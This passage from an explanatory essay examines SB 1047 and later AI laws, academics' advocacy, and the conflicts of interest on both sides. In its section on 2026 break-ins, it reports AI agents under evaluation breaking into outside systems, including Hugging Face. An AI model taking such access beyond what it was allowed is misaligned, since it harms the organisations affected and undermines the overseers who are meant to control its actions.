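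So Li had found a real gap, though one unlikely to matter soon. The paperwork would have cost little compared with a $100 million training run. The limit on release would have been more serious, because a university would probably train such a model in order to publish it. But a model that can help someone attack a power grid is just as dangerous when a university trains it. To justify an exemption, Li would have needed a reason to think academic models required less checking than commercial ones.

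### The break-ins of 2026

At least for cyberattacks, events have weakened the University of California researchers' 2024 objection that the bill's benefits were hypothetical. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform where many researchers share open models. The independent evaluator METR reported on the case in August, and in September Anthropic reported that its own models had entered outside systems during tests.

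These incidents show that a model under test can break into real organisations' systems, but not that a catastrophe was imminent. None is known to have caused mass casualties or close to $500 million of damage, so none would have reached the bill's threshold for critical harm.

The break-ins are also weak evidence about open-weight models, because the companies were running the models themselves. If the models were large enough to be covered, the bill's shutdown duty would have applied to them. The companies would probably also have had to report the break-ins within 72 hours, because the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. But the assessment required before a model's use would not have applied, because the companies were evaluating the models, and the bill exempted training and reasonable evaluation.

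The cases make Bengio's concern about future open models easier to understand. OpenAI and Anthropic could stop their own agents, but no company will be able to stop every copy of a model with the same abilities once people can download it.

### What California and New York passed instead

California's next attempt, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, regardless of training cost. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state and publish information about a new frontier model when they deploy it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

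SB 53 has no shutdown requirement. It also does not require developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, or forbid them to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and these two omissions matter more than the first for open weights. The law's definition of "deploy", which Counsel Stack reproduces, includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so a company that publishes weights must meet the disclosure rules. Giving outsiders access mainly so they can evaluate a model does not count as deployment, which helps academics who test unreleased models.

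The revenue test protects small companies better than it protects universities. Stanford has billions of dollars in annual revenue, so it might owe the same duties as a large company if it trained a model above the threshold.

An early 2025 New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act gave universities roughly the protection that SB 1047 lacked. It defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million and had spent over $100 million in total on training such models. The definition excluded accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were engaged in academic research. If a university transferred all its rights in a model to a company, the company would take on the developer's duties.

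Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to SB 53, partly by replacing its spending test with a revenue test. Counsel Stack's copy of the New York code still includes the language on academic research, though the amendments may have changed that language.

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | RAISE Act, with agreed amendments |
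|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP |
| Financial test | Training cost over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Revenue over $500 million |
| University exemption | None | None | For academic research, in the 2025 text |
| Shutdown duty | For copies the developer controls | None | None |
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

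The idea of a shutdown duty persists in a draft federal bill from July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have officials consider requiring the ability to intervene in AI systems by degrees, from slowing a system down or restricting users' access to shutting it off.

There is little evidence yet of how the state laws affect research. The RAISE Act has not taken effect, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. No published study appears to have separated SB 53's effect on open-weight releases or university work from companies' commercial reasons for keeping models closed. A finding of no harm would not prove Li wrong about SB 1047, because SB 53 omits the duty of care and the limit on release that were most likely to deter companies from publishing weights.

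## Should academics campaign for or against AI laws?

Li and Bengio owed their audience in August 2024 to their reputations in computer science, but much of what they disagreed about was law.

### Reasons to speak and to hold back

Academics have technical knowledge that legislators need. To decide whether fine-tuning a model should make someone a "developer", for example, a legislator has to understand what fine-tuning does, what it costs and how easily it removes safeguards. Companies can explain this too, but they have products to protect and can pay lobbyists to press their version. If academics stay silent, companies will do more of the explaining.

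Some academics also feel a duty to warn. If Bengio believes that AI systems may soon help people attack power grids, he can hardly wait until he is certain before saying so. Li could say the same about the damage she expected to universities. She was defending her own field's working conditions, which is as legitimate as a doctor speaking up about hospital legislation, but it made her a party to the dispute.

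One argument against campaigning is that knowing how to train a neural network does not help anyone predict how a court would read "reasonable care". Legal expertise would not have ended the argument over SB 1047, since Lessig and Lemley, both legally trained, reached opposite conclusions about the bill. But it might have prevented some mistakes, such as Li's belief that the bill threatened novice programmers. Another objection is that when famous academics campaign, politicians can cite them instead of making an argument.

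Many scientists also worry about losing trust. *Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?*, which reports interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the worry that the public may stop believing scientists who campaign from the worry that colleagues may doubt their ability to do objective work. Researchers have tested the first worry far more than the second.

### Advocates and honest brokers

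The political scientist Roger Pielke described four of these roles in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. A pure scientist publishes findings and leaves policy alone, and a science arbiter answers factual questions when asked. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice to one option, such as a veto. An honest broker lays out the range of options and their likely effects, and leaves the choice to elected officials. For SB 1047, an honest broker might have compared the bill as drafted with a version that exempted universities, a version without the limit on release, and a law on harmful uses.

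Li and Bengio were both issue advocates, a role Pielke accepts. He objects to scientists who campaign for a policy while presenting it as what the science requires. Neither Li nor Bengio hid a position, but Bengio came a little close to what Pielke objects to when he called the bill "technically sound". How much open research to give up for a lower risk of catastrophe is a question of values, which no result in computer science answers. Li's description of the bill's threshold as "arbitrary" has the same weakness, because any line a legislature draws is somewhat arbitrary.

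In practice, academics do not always fit neatly into Pielke's categories. The climate scientist Simon Donner prefers a continuum that runs from stating findings to calling for political action. Even an honest broker has to decide which options are worth listing.

### What advocacy does to public trust

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran an experiment in 2014 and published it in 2017. According to The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy*, they showed 1,235 American adults a biography of a fictional climate expert, Dr Dave Wilson, and a Facebook post by him. The post came in six versions, ranging from a report of recent findings to a call for a specific policy. Members of the team wrote in The Conversation that Wilson was just as credible when he argued for cutting carbon emissions at coal-fired power plants. His credibility fell only when he advocated building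 more nuclear plants, and Eos described that drop as slight. Ratings of the scientific community barely changed. But participants considered all of Wilson's statements more scientific than political, so the experiment provides little evidence about partisan campaigning.

A follow-up, *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), is closer to the SB 1047 dispute because it tested op-eds that called for legislation. Each of 2,453 Americans read an op-ed by the same Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some versions only described the dangers, some also proposed a mild law, such as one requiring signs about hand washing, and others also proposed a controversial law. Compared with only describing the dangers, calling for compulsory annual flu shots lowered his credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale, a little over a quarter of a standard deviation.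 Three of the other proposals raised it by 0.26 to 0.29 points, and four made no significant difference.

More recent work in the Netherlands found that advocacy had a small benefit for credibility. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 996 people a text in which a professor either stayed neutral or urged everyone to get rid of their garden tiles, which is not a very divisive subject. Average credibility was 5.1 out of 7 for the neutral professor and 5.3 for the advocate, but the advocate's readers were no more likely to feel called to act.

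Endorsing a politician is much riskier. For *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021 and told half of them that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. The other half read about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, the endorsement reduced trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. When Zhang offered participants articles about vaccines and new COVID variants, 23% of the Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s, compared with 37% of those who hadn't. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly at most, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

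Zhang also found that Trump supporters' trust in American scientists as a whole fell by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature"* (Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, 2024) reanalysed the data and confirmed the damage to *Nature*, but found weaker evidence of damage to scientists as a whole. It did not repeat the experiment, so it does not show whether a new sample would react the same way or how long the effect lasts.

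Protesting seems to damage a scientist's credibility more than writing articles does. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) asked 491 Americans to compare a scientist who attended rallies with one who gave public lectures. They judged the activist slightly less competent (d = 0.15, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small). In a second study, with 636 participants, trust in a scientist's expertise was lower by d = 0.63 when police had arrested the scientist at a protest, and trust in the scientist's field was lower by d = 0.25. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the protester, because the other scientist's profile mentioned patiently answering students' questions with "evidence-based information".

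Li and Bengio wrote op-eds about a bill, so the experiments by Kotcher's and Beall's teams are more relevant to them than Zhang's. SB 1047 also did not divide people neatly by party, since Wiener, who wrote it, and Newsom, who vetoed it, are both Democrats. On this evidence, fear of losing the public's trust was a weak reason for professors to stay out of the dispute. The risk of misreading the bill was a better reason, though they could have reduced that risk by asking a lawyer.

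The risk would grow if AI regulation became a partisan issue. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna et al., 2025) surveyed 71,922 people and found that majorities in most countries want scientists to take part in policymaking. But Thürmer and colleagues cite an American survey in which 67% of Democrats and only 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to play an active part in policy debates. None of these experiments tested what happens when two famous scientists contradict each other within nine days, or when readers later learn that one of them had a business interest.

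### Li's company and its investor

Li had such an interest. In early May 2024, Reuters' *Exclusive-Stanford AI leader Fei-Fei Li building 'spatial intelligence' startup* (2024) reported that she had recently raised seed money for a new company, and three sources named Andreessen Horowitz as an investor. By 17 July the company, World Labs, had raised about $100 million at a valuation above $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li reportedly raises $100M for new spatial intelligence startup* (2024), citing the *Financial Times*. Andreessen Horowitz sent its letter against SB 1047 on 2 August, and Li's article appeared four days later.

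Li did not mention World Labs or Andreessen Horowitz in the article. The author line described her only as a computer scientist widely known as the "Godmother of AI", so it also left out her post at Stanford. *Fortune*, which published the article, had reported the investment in May (Goldman, 2024), so its editors could have added a sentence about it themselves.

This proves less than it may seem to. World Labs builds models of three-dimensional space, and its initial funding came to $230 million, according to Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li*. SB 1047 would have applied to the company only if it spent more than two-fifths of that on a single training run. Li had also known the investor, Andreessen Horowitz, for a long time. The firm wrote on its website, a16z, that she had advised it on AI "many times in the past". There is no public evidence that the firm was involved in the article.

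Readers should have been told that Li was running a start-up funded by Andreessen Horowitz, because anyone who took her for a full-time professor would have misjudged her position. She wrote on behalf of "little tech", a phrase the firm had made the slogan of its political programme a month earlier.

*Fortune* disclosed more about Bengio, saying in a note below his article that Senator Wiener's office had "facilitated" it. This could mean anything from contacting the editor to helping with a draft, but readers could tell that Wiener, who wrote the bill, had wanted the article published.

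### Other interests on both sides

LeCun had the most obvious interest, because his employer, Meta, opposed the bill and published the leading American open-weight models. His defenders could reply that he had long championed open research and that his convictions may have drawn him to a company that published its work.

Ng ran AI Fund, which builds and finances AI start-ups, and had joined Amazon's board in April 2024. His interests were mixed. Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, whose chief executive told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, as Brice (2024) reported in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*.

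Opponents made similar charges against the bill's supporters. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, directed the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047. He had also co-founded Gray Swan AI, a company that tests the security of AI models. Critics pointed out in July 2024 that a law requiring audits might bring such a company customers. Hendrycks responded by giving up his stake and challenging the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same. Giving up the stake removed his financial interest, but his organisation's reputation still depended a good deal on the bill.

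Critics also pointed to the funding of AI safety research. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had funded both the Center for AI Safety and Russell's research centre at Berkeley, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. These ties are less direct than Li's ownership of a company, but they belong in the same category. Hinton had gone further than most people to remove a conflict of interest by leaving Google in 2023, partly so that he could speak about AI's dangers without considering the effect on his employer.

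### Why an interest does not refute an argument

Readers can check some of Li's claims without trusting her, for example by comparing what she wrote about the kill switch with the July text. Dismissing her because Andreessen Horowitz backed her start-up would have meant ignoring a real ambiguity in the bill.

Other claims rest on the writer's judgement. Li predicted that developers would "pull back and act defensively", and Bengio predicted that the bill would not hamper start-ups. Readers could not look up either prediction, so they had to decide how far to trust the person making it. A personal interest in the outcome is relevant to that decision. It also matters because people with something to gain can mislead by reporting only the true facts that help their case.

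Disclosure does little harm by comparison. Some scientists may fear that being open about their motives will make people trust them less. Elliott and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, found that a scientist who admitted to valuing economic growth was trusted less by three of four groups of participants. But when Hicks and Lobato repeated the experiment, they found no evidence that disclosure reduced trust. Both teams studied the disclosure of values, so their results apply only loosely to investments. Even if disclosing an investment reduces trust somewhat, that is hardly a reason to withhold it, because the extra trust would depend on readers not knowing about the investment.

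### Speaking for oneself and for a university

A university that campaigns faces a problem that a single professor does not, because its students and staff disagree. The classic statement of this view is the Kalven Report, written by a University of Chicago committee in 1967. The committee called the university the "home and sponsor of critics" and said the university should not itself be the critic. It made an exception for threats to the university's mission and to free inquiry.

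Stanford's Faculty Senate adopted a similar rule in May 2024, less than three months before Li's article. Under it, people speaking for the university should not give opinions on political controversies unless these directly affect its mission or legal obligations. The rule did not prevent Li from writing as an individual. Stanford itself might have qualified for the exception, since the bill could one day have applied to it. A statement limited to how the bill might affect Stanford would have been more useful to legislators than the university's opinion on catastrophic risk.

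Academics vary in how clearly they separate their own views from their institution's. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a 2025 press release about SB 53 from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quoted Jessica Newman, who directs an AI security programme at Berkeley, and noted that she was speaking for herself and not the university. It also quoted Clark Barrett, a Stanford computer scientist, who praised the bill after describing what "we" believe "at the Stanford Center for AI Safety", which he co-directs. His wording leaves it unclear whether the centre had taken a position or only Barrett had.

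### From opponent to adviser

Li's article soon reached politicians. Eight members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it. In a critical article that Cabinets of Wisdom excerpts, the journalist Garrison Lovely noted that both the members' letter and Pelosi's statement prominently cited Li without mentioning her company or its investor. Pelosi called her "California's top AI academic and researcher", which described Li's standing but didn't help voters judge whether she had understood the bill.

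It is much less clear whether the article changed the outcome. OpenAI and many other companies also lobbied against the bill, and Newsom did not give harm to open research as a reason for the veto. Pelosi had other things to consider, since Wiener was eyeing her seat in Congress, as Brice noted, and might have had to run against her daughter.

On the day of the veto, Newsom named Li, Cuéllar and Chayes as partners in developing guardrails. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported both Li's opposition to SB 1047 and the $230 million that World Labs had raised. None of the four professors who had written to state leaders in support of the bill was among the group's leaders. Newsom could have balanced the panel by pairing Li with Bengio or Russell.

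The group nonetheless worked differently from an opinion writer. Around twenty researchers contributed, including Joseph Gonzalez, who had signed the letter asking for a veto. They published a draft in March 2025, invited comments, and released the final report on 17 June. They drew on the history of other industries, including tobacco and oil companies that had concealed the harm they knew their products did.

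The report did not endorse any particular bill. Under the motto "trust, but verify", it recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices and testing, that states set up systems for reporting incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It also favoured independent testing of models, with legal protection for researchers who do it in good faith, and warned against using training computation alone to decide which models to regulate.

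The report gave more weight to catastrophic risk than Li had in her article. According to the final version, evidence that AI models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had grown since the March draft, as had evidence for concerns about losing control of AI.

Wiener then based SB 53 partly on the group's recommendations for published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. He left out its recommended legal protection for independent testers, which would have helped academics directly. When Newsom signed the law in September 2025, Li, Cuéllar and Chayes said it moved the state towards the principles in their report.

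This was closer to honest brokering than the article had been, although the group recommended a direction rather than only listing the alternatives. Pielke thought that the role usually suits a committee better than an individual, because members can catch each other's omissions. But the work took nine months, and in August 2024 the Legislature was weeks from a final vote. Academics who thought the bill was either a mistake or badly needed could not have waited for a report.

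### Li and Bengio since the veto

Li still argued for restraint in a February 2025 *Financial Times* article. She asked policymakers to base AI governance on science, not "science fiction", and to protect open-source developers and academics. The first request is less neutral than it sounds, because people disagree about which dangers are fictional, and investors had used the phrase "science fiction" to dismiss the risks behind SB 1047.

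Bengio has alternated between Pielke's roles. In 2025 he supported New York's RAISE Act, and that October he joined Hinton and Russell in signing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, whose 2026 edition, like the previous one, summarises evidence without recommending particular policies. Doing both is not improper, but readers have to notice whether he is advocating a policy or summarising evidence.

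Other scholars campaigned for SB 813, a 2025 California bill under which state-approved private organisations would certify AI developers and certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. Their letter, *Open Letter: The Merits of SB 813*, appeared on the website of Fathom, a nonprofit that promoted the bill. The signers called the framework "novel and promising", citing their "decades of collective research" in AI, technology policy and governance. That expertise suits the subject better than computer science alone, since the bill's main provision concerned liability. Fathom states that it takes no money from corporations, including frontier AI companies, but this does not cover the signers' investments.
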